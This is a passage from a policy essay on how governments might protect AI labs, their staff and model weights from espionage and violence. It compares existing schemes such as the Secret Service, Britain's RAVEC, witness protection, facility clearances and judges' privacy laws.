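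The government took a step in that direction on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. A note from the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

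The Commerce Department first eased its controls on 26 June, when a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, but Just Security warns that it could impose the same controls on any lab's next model.

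The order relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who types a question and reads the answer probably receives no controlled technology. An employee who works directly with the weights probably does. Such an order can therefore most easily reach labs' foreign staff. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that these employees may include the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government.

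The order was both too broad and too narrow to single out risky individuals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Yet the order shut out a British engineer on a work visa. It did not cover US citizens or permanent residents, so a permanent resident with close ties to the Chinese army could have kept access if Anthropic had been able to tell which users the order covered. Review by other agencies might have caught this mismatch, but S&P Global (2026) reports that there was none, and that the official in charge of export controls said none was needed.

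Just Security suggests looking at what people do instead. US rules on military technology already let some companies screen foreign employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties there, rather than exclude them for their nationality alone. This is fairer and probably more effective, but it still requires judgement, because the rules also count continuing contact with a country's nationals, which would include a Chinese researcher's weekly calls to her mother. Just Security accepts that some Chinese employees would have to stay away from tests meant to draw weapons information out of a model, because the law gives them almost no chance of getting a licence. The draft SL5 standard leaves open how to screen people who are not US citizens.

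Nationality should count differently in deciding whom to protect. A foreign engineer can copy the same model weights as an American colleague, so the public-harm ground for protection applies equally to both. She may also be in more danger, because her home government may know her family, and if her visa depends on her job, a spy can threaten her job and visa together. These are reasons to give her a briefing and a named contact sooner than a colleague with no such ties.

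She will use that contact only if she trusts the people on the other end. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. But of 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 still at US institutions six years later and ten at Chinese ones. Someone in that group who hears from a Chinese intelligence officer can give the FBI information that it might get nowhere else. A lab could encourage such reports by promising that no employee will lose her job just for making a prompt report, even if the lab has to suspend her access to the weights while officials look into the approach.

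## What protected companies and people would owe in return

An engineer who tells the FBI that a foreign spy approached them already gives the government something useful in return for its help. Some proposals would require much more, including expensive security standards, government vetting of staff and limits on what a lab may publish. Whether these demands are fair depends on what kind of arrangement protection is meant to be.

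Protection could be a free public service, like a fire brigade. Companies and people would get help because they need it, and would owe nothing beyond their taxes. A small example is *Secure Innovation*, security advice for technology start-ups from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center and its partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Founders can read it without promising anything in return.

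A company could accept duties in exchange for government help and remain free to refuse both. Or the government could make security a condition of doing the work at all, as it does for American nuclear power stations, whose operators must maintain armed guards to keep their licences. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. The least risky models would stay unregulated. Developers of the riskiest would need government-audited data centres and staff with federal clearances, and the government would treat those models and the methods behind them as state secrets.

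These arrangements differ in what happens when a company refuses. A start-up that ignores free advice loses only the advice. A lab that turns down an exchange carries on without the help, which leaves the public less safe if the lab holds a dangerous model. A lab that rejects a condition of the work has to stop the work. Stopping removes the danger of theft, but enforcing the condition requires a law, and Arnold's version of the condition would also stop researchers from publishing their own methods.

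### The case for an exchange

Under Feith's proposed "compact," the government would provide frontier labs with intelligence, vetting, help with investigations, and a fast joint response to attacks. In return, the labs would take on duties covering privileged access, monitoring, the security of contractors and other outsiders, and their own response to incidents.

Without such duties, public help could reward neglect. Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that American companies treat defence against China's Ministry of State Security "like a compliance issue". He said top executives typically don't care, because they think about quarterly earnings while espionage "can be a five year problem". An executive who expects the government to step in has even less reason to care. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Economic Espionage* says that counterintelligence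 uses resources a company could spend on growth. Protecting a careless lab at public expense would therefore be unfair to a competitor that had paid for its own security.

Some labs are careful without being required to be. Anthropic had already hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, according to Ma, and has hired more each year since, though it was under no compact to do so. Hiring figures are weak evidence of how well the staff do their jobs, but they suggest that fear of theft is enough to make some firms spend money on security.

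Government help can also be wasted on a firm that leaves its systems insecure. Arnold cites a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which found that attackers could paralyse data centres for less than $20,000. Suppose spies have a 10% chance each year of stealing a lab's weights over its network, and an independent 50% chance of stealing them through an insider because rules on staff access are lax. The total chance of theft is 55%. A government team that cut the network risk to 2% would reduce the total only to 51%. If the lab had already cut the insider risk to 10%, the same team would reduce the total from 19% to about 12%. Securing the careless lab's network might achieve nothing against a spy who picks the easier route.

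This is a good reason to attach duties to scarce help, such as an emergency cyber team, but not to briefings, which take few resources to provide and may be how a careless lab learns that it has a problem.

### Why companies might refuse

Making protection conditional on duties works only if a company wants the protection more than it dislikes the duties. A ten-person start-up may want help badly but be unable to meet a standard written with OpenAI in mind, while a negligent lab may not want help at all. If either holds a dangerous secret, leaving it unprotected mainly harms people outside the company. Officials therefore can't easily threaten to withhold help when the public would suffer most, and the lab's managers know it. The more dangerous a lab's secrets are, the stronger the case for requiring basic security by law instead of making it a condition of protection.

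For less dangerous secrets, the government could help first and set conditions later, which would deter fewer firms. An emergency team could clean up after a break-in at any eligible company. The company would then have six months to fix the weakness that let the intruder in, with free advice if it was small. A rich company that did nothing would pay the full cost of the team's next visit. Feith similarly proposes offering start-ups voluntary help first and adding obligations later.

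Large labs may have other reasons to refuse. In Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry, argues that AI companies handle technology key to defence without the security and oversight expected of a defence contractor. She adds that some labs might not want that oversight. The programme's examples are the Nvidia affair, the alleged bugging at OpenAI and the case of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. A court has since overturned part of Ding's conviction, though he still received a prison sentence.

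A company that does classified work for the US armed forces has to admit government inspectors, limit the influence of foreign owners and make its cleared staff report foreign travel. These rules would burden a lab with international investors and researchers more than they burden an arms maker. They would also cost the lab more, because a defence contractor can usually include much of its security spending in the price it charges the government, while a lab that sells mostly to private customers cannot. Ibrahim's comparison is a good argument for closer oversight of the teams and computers that handle the most dangerous models, but a weaker one for treating a whole lab as an arms maker.

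Some companies also doubt that they would get much back. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives say the help is often one-sided. The executives presumably mean that they tell investigators more than they hear in return. Their complaint is hard to test from outside, because investigators can't reveal everything they know, and a company may never learn of a plot that officials stopped. Still, a firm that repeatedly reports suspicious job applicants and hears nothing back has little reason to keep reporting them.

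The government should therefore have obligations too. Officials could promise to answer each report within two days, say whether the company needs to act and, as far as secrecy allows, explain later what came of the report. Feith accepts the general point, writing that the government "has to make that relationship valuable".

Admitting to a problem can also bring unwelcome attention. Deeks and Eichensehr write that the Nvidia allegations created an opportunity for tougher export controls on chips. A chip maker that finds a spy in its offices may now wonder whether calling the FBI will bring help or new limits on its sales.

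Officials who can grant or withhold protection may also be tempted to ask for things unrelated to security. The Trump administration has taken a stake in Intel and made chip companies hand over a percentage of their profits from sales to China in exchange for export licences (Eichensehr and Deeks, 2026, *National Security and the New Command Economy*). It justified both on grounds of national security. A lab that has refused certain military uses of its models, as Anthropic has, might fear that officials would raise those uses again when offering protection. A published rule could limit a company's duties to those that make the protection work, such as fixing known flaws, and forbid officials from asking for shares, discounts or access to models.

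Employees can also object that they did not choose their employer's bargain. A researcher may receive death threats while her employer is refusing to meet the government's standards for cyber defence. Those threats have nothing to do with the company's cyber defences, so denying her help would punish her for her employer's decision. Or the employer may accept the standards and agree to let officials monitor its staff outside work, in return for benefits that go mostly to the company.

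Conditions on a company should therefore affect only the help the company itself gets. A person with government bodyguards would still owe them some cooperation, such as telling them where she is going and following their instructions in an emergency. Protected witnesses accept similar duties. These duties are fair even when the protection is free, because they exist to keep the person alive.

### When protection becomes control

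Frazier warns that an expert's own government may be more dangerous to them than its enemies are. His example is the Soviet geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, who travelled around the world, including to the United States, to study farming. The Soviet state benefited from his travels for years, but it stopped him from going abroad after 1933, seized him in 1940, and accused him of spying for Britain. A court sentenced him to death in 1941. The authorities later commuted the sentence, but he died in prison in 1943 after long malnutrition.

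Vavilov's arrest is evidence that a record of someone's travels and contacts can harm them once a government turns against them. It is weak evidence that schemes to protect experts become oppressive, because it did not result from such a scheme. Frazier's own proposed information channel would collect such records. He concludes that governments must pair protection for experts with protection against "excessive state action".

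The American atomic bomb project is a closer parallel. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how scientists and their families at Los Alamos lived in government-run housing while officials monitored their communication with the outside world. Many accepted this because of the war, but the government could still use the information it had collected after the war ended. In 1943, an army counterintelligence officer secretly recorded an interview with Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director. Eleven years later, government lawyers used the transcript against him at the hearing that ended his security clearance.

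Control can also backfire. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and the US government then kept him from leaving the country for five years. When it let him go, he moved to China and led its missile development. Frazier suggests that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring about 50 of its researchers who had spent time at American institutions and impeding their return to China, though he says he doesn't endorse this. Qian's case is a good reason not to endorse it, since talented foreigners will avoid a country that may not let them leave.

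China has pressured AI experts to stay home. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers would give away secrets, or that the United States would detain them to gain leverage in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. Soon after, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's owner was holding their passports.

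The fear of detention had some basis, because Canada had arrested a senior Huawei executive at America's request in 2018. Warning a researcher about that risk protects her, but taking away her passport protects the company's secrets and stops her from deciding for herself whether a trip is worth the danger.

American courts would be very unlikely to accept a general travel ban on AI researchers, but researchers could be pressured into accepting travel limits without one. Suppose a lab let only protected staff work on its best models, and protected staff had to clear their holidays with an official. A researcher who wanted to travel freely would then have to change jobs.

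### What consent requires

Frazier insists that any relocation programme be voluntary. A signed form isn't enough to ensure that; a person should also be able to refuse protection without losing anything else. An engineer who turns down a bodyguard should keep her job, her visa and her access to ordinary police help. A lab that declines one of the White House memorandum's partnerships for "willing" companies should not lose an unrelated government contract.

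Vetting is different because a mistake can harm other people. A lab can fairly require an engineer to pass a background check before she gets access to the weights, even if she would rather not. But it shouldn't call the check voluntary, and it should offer other work to existing staff who object.

People also need the right to leave a scheme at short notice without giving a reason. Officials could warn a departing participant about remaining dangers but could not keep her in the scheme for her own good. She would still have to keep any secret intelligence she had seen to herself, though that duty should give officials no say over where she lives or whom she works for. Leaving is much harder for a family that has moved across the country and changed schools than for someone who only has guards. Such families should get independent legal advice before they agree to move, and money to move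 back if they change their minds within a year.

Consent also depends on what happens to the information. Frazier warns that officials might abuse it for "political or institutional aims". Officials who assess threats should therefore not share their files with immigration officials, tax officials or the person's employer. They could delete travel plans after an uneventful trip and keep a log of everyone who opens a file.

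A rule limiting what disclosures can be used for would need an exception for evidence of spying or planned violence, and people should know about that exception before they disclose anything. But a rule with that exception would not have protected Oppenheimer, because the officer who recorded him was investigating Soviet espionage. The rule therefore also needs a time limit, so that officials must either act on a suspicion or eventually delete the record of it.

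### Protesters and customers

People outside a protection scheme may lose privacy because of it without having a chance to consent. Boguslaw (2026) reports in *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* that the company is building an extensive system to monitor opponents of rapid AI development and predict incidents. His evidence includes job postings and a podcast interview with two of Anthropic's security managers. One of them, Keon Ellison, described an executive's visit to a city where activists were planning a protest. Samdesk, which Anthropic pays to detect risks, gave about an hour's warning that the organisers had moved the protest forward. The security team then took the executive into a hotel through the service entrance, according to Ulaş (2026) in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle*, an article on a Turkish culture website.

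Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment, though Ulaş reports that it rejects the allegations. The hotel episode is fairly harmless, since the protest was public and avoiding it did not harm the protesters. Trying to predict who will commit a crime is more worrying, because most people who fit a prediction will have done nothing wrong. But a job posting describes what a company wants its staff to do, so this evidence does not prove that Anthropic keeps files on individual protesters.

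Ulaş also relays a San Francisco Standard report about a man who told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had a rifle and was targeting the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic informed the police but refused to give them the conversation, citing its internal policies. The man later told the newspaper he had been joking. Reporting a threat that names a victim and a weapon is reasonable. Withholding the conversation protected the man's privacy but made it harder for the police to judge whether he was serious.

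A government protection scheme could leave protesters with less privacy. The First Amendment, which protects speech and protest, restrains the government but not private companies, so a lab can gather information about peaceful protesters that the police would need a good reason to collect. If the lab then passed its files to the police through a protection partnership, the police would have the information without having to justify collecting it.

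A protected company should owe duties to outsiders as well as to the government. It should give officials a person's name only when it has evidence of a specific threat or crime, and it should not keep a file on anyone merely for protesting. An independent auditor could check compliance with both rules. The police should reject reports that describe only someone's opinions.

Customers would also give up some privacy. Feith wants labs to fight distillation with stronger identity checks, closer monitoring and limits on how fast an account can send questions. Those measures might stop a foreign developer, but a patient would have to give her name before asking about an embarrassing illness. A lab could spare most people by checking the identities of heavy users only, but it would then miss some of the campaigns Feith describes, which spread their questions over tens of thousands of accounts.

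### Who pays

If taxpayers pay for everything, small start-ups and threatened critics can apply for protection they couldn't otherwise afford, but so can a lab that would otherwise have bought the same guards. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center argues that the private sector alone lacks the resources and expertise to stop foreign theft. Companies do lack the government's secret intelligence, and small firms often lack resources and expertise, but a large lab can afford its own fences. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposes that the Justice Department give funding and direct legal support to companies that have suffered losses from espionage. The article also calls for companies to invest more in their own security, but they would have less reason to do so if the government covered their losses, unless it paid only those that had taken reasonable precautions.

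Charging companies the full cost would discourage waste, but it would also deter some firms that ought to apply. Suppose a security assessment costs $100,000 and would save a start-up $40,000 in expected losses and the public $300,000. The start-up would decline at full price, even though the assessment is worth more than three times its cost. It would accept at $30,000. A large lab with far more to lose would probably pay the full price, so a scheme that charged full fees would mostly serve large labs. Frazier's subsidy would lower the price, and he thinks it might also lead labs to compete for staff by offering better protection.

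Under an industry levy, companies would pay for the protection service whether or not they used it, so even a careless lab would have a reason to ask for help. Airline passengers in the United States help fund airport security in a similar way, through a fee on their tickets. A charge on computing could raise a useful sum at a very low rate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone is now spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year. A 0.125% levy on that would raise $50 million, enough to employ 200 specialists at $250,000 each. The danger is that the companies paying would expect to decide who gets covered, and they would be unlikely to choose whistleblowers or critics.

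No single source of money suits every form of protection. The table shows one possible division.

| Help | Who could pay | Who would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings and a named contact | Taxpayers | Almost anyone with a plausible reason, including critics |
| Security assessments and emergency cyber help | An industry levy, plus fees for rich firms that ignore advice | Start-ups, and labs that want value for their levy |
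| Guards and barriers at offices | The company | Firms that think they need them |
| Bodyguards for a threatened person | The employer if it can, otherwise taxpayers | People in serious danger, whoever they work for |

An employer that pays for a researcher's bodyguards can withdraw them on the day she resigns or reports the company to a regulator, when she may need them most. If the government agreed in advance to provide guards for the next few months, she could leave her job without losing her protection.

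## How existing protection schemes choose whom to cover

American and British officials have decided for decades who gets bodyguards, secret warnings and background checks. Some schemes cover whoever holds a certain office. Others depend on a committee's judgement, a witness's testimony, a government contract or the damage an attack could do. Nobody designed these schemes for AI companies, but they show how each way of choosing works in practice and how it can fail.

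### A list of offices: the Secret Service

In section 3056 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, Congress lists the people the Secret Service may guard. They include the president, the vice president, the people elected to succeed them, and their immediate families. The list also covers former presidents and their spouses for life, former presidents' children under 16, and visiting heads of foreign states and governments. Officials don't have to show that any of these people is in danger. Eligibility depends on public office or family relationship, which leaves little room for dispute about who qualifies.

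A few entries on the list require a decision. Candidates for president and vice president qualify if they are "major", a word Congress did not define. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides who qualifies after consulting the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate and a fifth person whom those leaders choose. The president can also order protection for distinguished foreign visitors and for Americans on special official missions abroad. Presidents have ordered protection for people not on the list too, such as national security advisers.

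Section 3056 authorises protection but provides no appeal against a refusal. Everyone on the list except the president, the vice president and their elected successors may decline protection. For many people, it ends at a fixed point, such as a child's 16th birthday or a former president's spouse's remarriage. A former vice president loses it after six months, though the Secretary can restore it temporarily if conditions warrant. The sitting president can end protection granted by presidential order at any time, and some former officials lost theirs this way in 2025.

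Even when rules are clear, people argue over what they should be. In 1965 Congress gave former presidents protection for life. In 1994 it cut this to ten years for anyone who first became president after 1996. It restored lifetime protection in 2013, six years before George W. Bush would have been the first to lose it under the ten-year limit.

A list can also leave out people in danger until one of them has died. The first law on guarding major candidates dates from 6 June 1968, the day Robert Kennedy died after a gunman shot him during his presidential campaign. Congress has sometimes acted earlier. According to notes in the U.S. Code, it passed temporary laws in 1977, 1980 and 1993 that let the president extend protection for certain outgoing officials and their families for up to six months, after determining that they might be in "significant danger". A list of AI jobs would need a similar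 exception, because attackers might start to target a new kind of job before Congress knew about it.

### A committee's judgement: RAVEC and the Duke of Sussex

In Britain, the Executive Committee for the Protection of Royalty and Public Figures (RAVEC) makes most decisions about whom to protect. Its members come from the Home Office, the Metropolitan Police, the Royal Household, the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office. The Home Secretary answers to Parliament for the committee's decisions but doesn't make them. An independent chair made them until 2021. Since then, the chair's main role has been to help the members agree, and the chair decides only if they can't.

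RAVEC publishes very little about its work. The best account of it is in the High Court's *Duke of Sussex v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2024), although the judge removed many details for security reasons. An assessment normally has three steps:

1. Specialists with access to secret intelligence write a threat assessment, and the committee accepts their conclusions.
2. A Risk Management Board considers how vulnerable the person is and what would follow from a successful attack. It uses a set of "reasonable worst-case scenarios" that the committee approves each year.
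3. The committee decides what protection to give, taking into account how much risk ministers are willing to tolerate. It reviews its decisions at least once a year.

The committee's 2021 terms of reference express this as a formula in which capability plus intent equals threat, threat plus vulnerability equals likelihood, and likelihood plus impact equals risk. Literally adding capability to intent would give a high threat score to a trained soldier with no wish to hurt anyone, so the formula works better as a checklist. Shaun Hipgrave, a Home Office director, told the court that the exercise is "always judgmental and evaluative rather than mechanistic".

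Most people under RAVEC's protection qualify because of their role, and a few because of exceptional circumstances. Prince Harry, the Duke of Sussex, had police protection as a working member of the Royal Family. In January 2020 he and his wife gave up their official duties, and they moved to Canada and then California. They expected to still need security, partly because right-wing extremists had targeted the family.

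Under RAVEC's 2017 policy, the committee would evaluate a risk analysis from the board before deciding whom to protect. At a meeting in Buckingham Palace on 27 January, the chair, Sir Richard Mottram, agreed to commission such an analysis for the duke. A month later he decided it was unnecessary because officials would consider each of the duke's future visits separately. On 28 February he wrote to the Queen's private secretary that the duke's existing police protection would end by 31 March. Mottram had read three new threat assessments, but the board had not analysed the duke's case since April 2019.

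Under the new arrangement, officials wanted 28 days' notice of a visit before deciding what protection to provide. In June 2021 they learned of a charity event at Kew Gardens only 19 days before it took place. One of the duke's security staff said that photographers ambushed the duke's car several times on the way back. The duke took this very seriously because his mother, Diana, had died in a car crash while photographers were chasing her. RAVEC holds that its job is to protect people from those who want to hurt them, and that others should deal with reckless photographers.

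The duke sued in September 2021. He argued that Mottram had broken the committee's policy without a good reason and had ignored the likely effects of a successful attack on him. He also argued that his position was comparable to that of the people RAVEC protects for exceptional reasons, and that nobody had explained the policy to him or given him a fair chance to make his case.

Mr Justice Lane rejected all these arguments in February 2024. He held that the duke was reading an internal document as if it were an Act of Parliament. Mottram was an expert and could reasonably conclude that looking at each visit would be more useful than a general analysis of someone who lived abroad. The duke's private secretary had attended the January meeting and could have put his case. RAVEC did not have to tell him about other people's protection, which was secret. Lane added that a risk analysis was a tool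 for officials rather than a right or a benefit, and that Mottram would have reached the same decision even if he had heard everything the duke wanted to say.

The duke appealed on narrower grounds and lost in May 2025. According to the Court of Appeal's summary, *The Duke of Sussex v. The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the only legal issue was whether Mottram had departed from the policy without good reason. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge, found that he had departed from it, but with good reason. The policy was unpublished and concerned a field in which the officials had unrivalled experience. Documents from the time explained why Mottram had not asked for the analysis. Special arrangements were also sensible for someone moving in and out of the protected group. A new analysis would probably have confirmed the earlier findings on threat and impact without helping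 officials plan for uncertain future visits. Vos called the duke's arguments "powerful and moving", but concluded that feeling badly treated did not give him a legal claim.

The duke had also offered to pay for police protection himself. Officials refused because, in their view, a person either qualifies for it or doesn't. The Metropolitan Police argued that it would be wrong to put officers in danger because someone could afford to pay them, according to *Prince Harry refused permission to apply for judicial review* (2023), a note from the barristers' chambers 3 Raymond Buildings. A judge refused to let the duke challenge the decision. The United States does allow some private money. Since the 1990s the Secret Service has been able to accept donations towards the cost of guarding former presidents when they travel to give paid speeches, but former presidents don't have to pay to qualify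 for protection.

The case shows how little a court can do for someone who disagrees with an expert committee. The judges considered whether officials had followed a lawful process and had reasons for their decision, not whether the duke was safe enough. An AI executive who lost protection under a similar scheme could expect the same treatment, and would probably never see the threat assessment either.

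### Danger plus usefulness: witness protection

The US witness protection programme covers witnesses who are in danger and can help a prosecution. Under the U.S. Code's *Witness relocation and protection*, the Attorney General may protect a witness in a case about organised crime or another serious offence. The Attorney General must first determine that someone is likely to commit a violent crime against the witness, or a related offence such as witness tampering. The programme can also cover the witness's family and close associates.

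A prosecutor normally applies on the witness's behalf. The Attorney General then considers the witness's criminal record, the results of a psychological evaluation and the importance of the testimony. Officials must also consider whether another witness could provide similar evidence and whether a less drastic measure would keep this one safe. Many protected witnesses are criminals themselves, so the Attorney General must consider the danger to their new neighbours and reject any witness for whom that danger outweighs the need for protection.

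In an emergency, protection can start before these checks are complete. Every adult must sign an agreement, with duties such as testifying and obeying the law. A rejected applicant has little recourse, because the statute bars claims for damages over decisions about whether to protect someone. Protection lasts as long as the Attorney General thinks the danger does. The Attorney General can end it early if someone seriously breaks the agreement or lies about it, but must first give that person notice and reasons. Courts cannot review a decision to end protection early.

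Requiring that a person be both in danger and useful keeps the programme small. It also leaves out some people in great danger, such as a gang member's former girlfriend who knows nothing about his crimes. A similar rule for AI might require that a person face a credible threat and have access to a dangerous model. That would be a sensible test for costly help like relocation, but it would exclude a critic of AI companies who had received death threats.

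The comparison is weaker for judging how useful someone is. A prosecutor can say fairly precisely what a trial would lose without a witness, but a lab would find it much harder to say how losing a particular scientist would affect its research.

### Status that follows a contract: facility clearances

A facility clearance is official permission for a company to handle classified information. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. A company can't apply for a clearance on its own. A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, usually because of a contract that involves classified information.

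The responsible security agency must then determine that the company needs the information to meet a legitimate government need and that giving it access is consistent with national security. The agency looks at the company's record and at who owns it. Senior managers, security staff and anyone else whose work involves the secrets need personal clearances. A company under foreign ownership, control or influence is ineligible until it has put safeguards in place, such as giving American directors control over its classified work, according to the Code of Federal Regulations.

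A clearance mainly imposes duties on a company, but it also gives the company's staff access to secret warnings and to officials who investigate suspicious approaches. A company without a sponsor isn't considered for a clearance, so it gets none of this. Companies that are refused are unlikely to win in court, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a security clearance, and judges have rarely questioned clearance decisions since. A company can lose its clearance when it no longer needs classified information or when officials decide that its access has become too risky.

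The Department of Homeland Security runs the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program for companies without classified contracts. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the program gives clearances to selected staff at important firms, including banks and power plants. This may suit AI labs better than ordinary clearances, because a company can receive classified warnings without working for the armed forces. But the program covers companies that officials count as critical infrastructure, and AI doesn't yet have its own sector, although information technology does.

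### A confidential list: section 9

In February 2013 President Obama issued Executive Order 13636, *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*. Section 9 ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyberattack could plausibly cause a regional or national disaster that harmed people's health and safety, the economy or national security. Officials therefore choose companies by the harm an attack could cause, and don't first have to show that anyone is planning one.

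The agencies responsible for each sector supply information, and the Secretary applies the same criteria to every sector. The Secretary then tells the owners confidentially that they are on the list and why. An owner who disagrees can submit evidence and ask for reconsideration. The order sets up no separate process for adding a company that thinks it was wrongly left out. The Secretary updates the list every year, so a company can come off it when an attack on its systems would no longer be so serious.

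The benefits of being listed are mostly priority. According to National Law Review's *President Obama Issues Executive Order Improving Critical Infrastructure*, the order envisaged giving classified threat information to eligible infrastructure companies. In 2017 President Trump told agencies to work out what else they could do for the companies on the list. The Department of Homeland Security's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk* (2018), a summary of their report, says officials still maintained the list annually. In 2024 President Biden ordered a similar confidential list of "systemically important entities", and it is unclear whether officials still keep the original one.

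This test is close to the public-harm ground for protecting AI companies, but Obama's order was written with power cuts and bank failures in mind. People suffer at once if hackers shut down an electricity grid, whereas if hackers copy a model's weights, the lab may carry on as normal and the harm comes later, when the thief uses the model. The words "national security" may be broad enough to include such a theft, but the order forbids the Secretary to list commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. A chatbot is arguably both, so the government would be wise to write a new test for AI instead of relying on this one.

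### A right for a whole group: judges' addresses

Some schemes protect a whole group without assessing each person. After the murder of Judge Esther Salas's son, Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in December 2022. It covers federal judges, including retired ones, and their immediate families. A judge can ask a website in writing to remove personal information such as a home address. The website normally has 72 hours to comply, and the judge can sue if it ignores the request. The Act also bans data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, from knowingly trading in the information of judges and their families.

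Websites and data brokers bear most of the cost, so covering another judge costs the government very little. Attackers use this kind of information. According to *Data Broker Threats Public Officials* (2025), a leaflet from the privacy group EPIC, court documents show that the man accused of murdering the Minnesota lawmaker Melissa Hortman and her husband used brokers' websites to find lawmakers' homes.

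But the law exempts credit-reporting agencies and many financial companies. Before it passed, EPIC complained that these exemptions would cover almost all data brokers. Removing an address also helps little if someone has already copied it, and a determined attacker can follow a judge home from court.

Such laws restrict free speech as well. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press warned that the federal bill would seriously obstruct reporting on judges' conduct. For instance, a journalist might need to mention a judge's property to show a conflict of interest. *Judicial Security in the Data Economy* (Ciolli, 2026) reports that several states have similar laws and that at least one federal court has struck down parts of one under the First Amendment.

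Once one group has this protection, others ask for it. New Jersey's law covers judges, prosecutors and law enforcement officers. Vermont legislator Monique Priestley introduced a similar bill partly to start a debate about "who deserves privacy", according to Privacy Daily's *Violence Against Minnesota Lawmakers Could Prompt State Regulation, Registry of Data Brokers* (2025). The bill later grew to cover victims' advocates and others. The US Senate has passed a bill for members of Congress, their families and some staff, according to PolicyRisk's *A bill to improve the safety and security of Members of Congress*. A Lawfare article criticizes a proposal of this kind for leaving people whose stalkers had bought their addresses from search websites off its list of those at risk.

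Because this form of protection costs so little, it would be fairer to offer it to anyone who has received a credible threat, whether or not they work in AI, than to add AI staff to the list of covered groups.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who qualifies | Who decides | Main evidence | Challenging a refusal | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Service | Holders of listed offices, their families, major candidates | Congress, with some choices left to the president and Homeland Security | Office or family tie | No procedure in the statute | Fixed dates and events, or a president's decision |
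| RAVEC | People whose role or risk justifies it | A committee of officials, police and courtiers | Threat, vulnerability and impact | In court, on legal grounds only | After a review |
| Witness protection | Witnesses in serious cases who are in danger | Attorney General | Danger and value of testimony | Very little recourse | When the danger passes, or for breaking the agreement |
| Facility clearance | Companies that need secrets for government work | The responsible security agency | Sponsor, ownership, managers' backgrounds | Rarely succeeds | When the need ends or the risk is too great |
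| Section 9 list | Infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic | Secretary of Homeland Security | Likely consequences | Listed owners can ask for reconsideration | Removal at a yearly update |
| Judges' data | Federal judges and their families | Congress, then each judge who makes a request | Office or family tie | A judge can sue the website | Continues after retirement |

### A chief executive, an engineer and a start-up

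The head of a large AI lab would get little protection from these schemes. The job is not on the Secret Service's list of protected offices, so coverage would require a president's order. The president could direct the Secret Service to protect the head of a French AI company visiting Washington as a distinguished foreign visitor, but the statute has no similar category for an American executive at home.

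A committee like RAVEC would at least consider an American chief executive's case. An attack like the one on Altman's home would be strong evidence of intent, but the committee would also ask how his death would affect the country. In the Duke of Sussex's case, RAVEC gave weight to the fact that an attack would do less harm to the work of the state once he had given up his official duties. A chief executive has no such duties. He might get protection for a few weeks after a specific threat, but he couldn't pay the police to stay longer. He would also be a potential witness against his attacker, but the Attorney General would have to consider alternatives to witness protection, such as his company's guards.

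An engineer who can copy the model weights faces a different risk, because a spy is more likely to offer her money than to attack her. Bodyguard schemes don't protect against bribery. A facility clearance would help more, since her employer would have to vet her and teach her to report suspicious contacts, but this would apply only if she worked on a classified project. A spy could instead approach a colleague who had the same access to the weights but needed no clearance because he worked only on commercial products. The engineer might qualify for witness protection, but only after she had reported a spy, agreed to testify and faced a threat of violence.

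The ten-person start-up does worst. The Secret Service, RAVEC and the witness programme protect people, so they could protect a founder but not the company's secrets. Without a government contract, the start-up has no obvious sponsor for a clearance, and a foreign investor could make it ineligible anyway. It could meet the section 9 test if a theft from it would be catastrophic, but officials would have to know that the company existed and understand its technology. A law on home addresses could cover its staff as easily as a large lab's, but it wouldn't protect the company's computers, which would interest most spies more.

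### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

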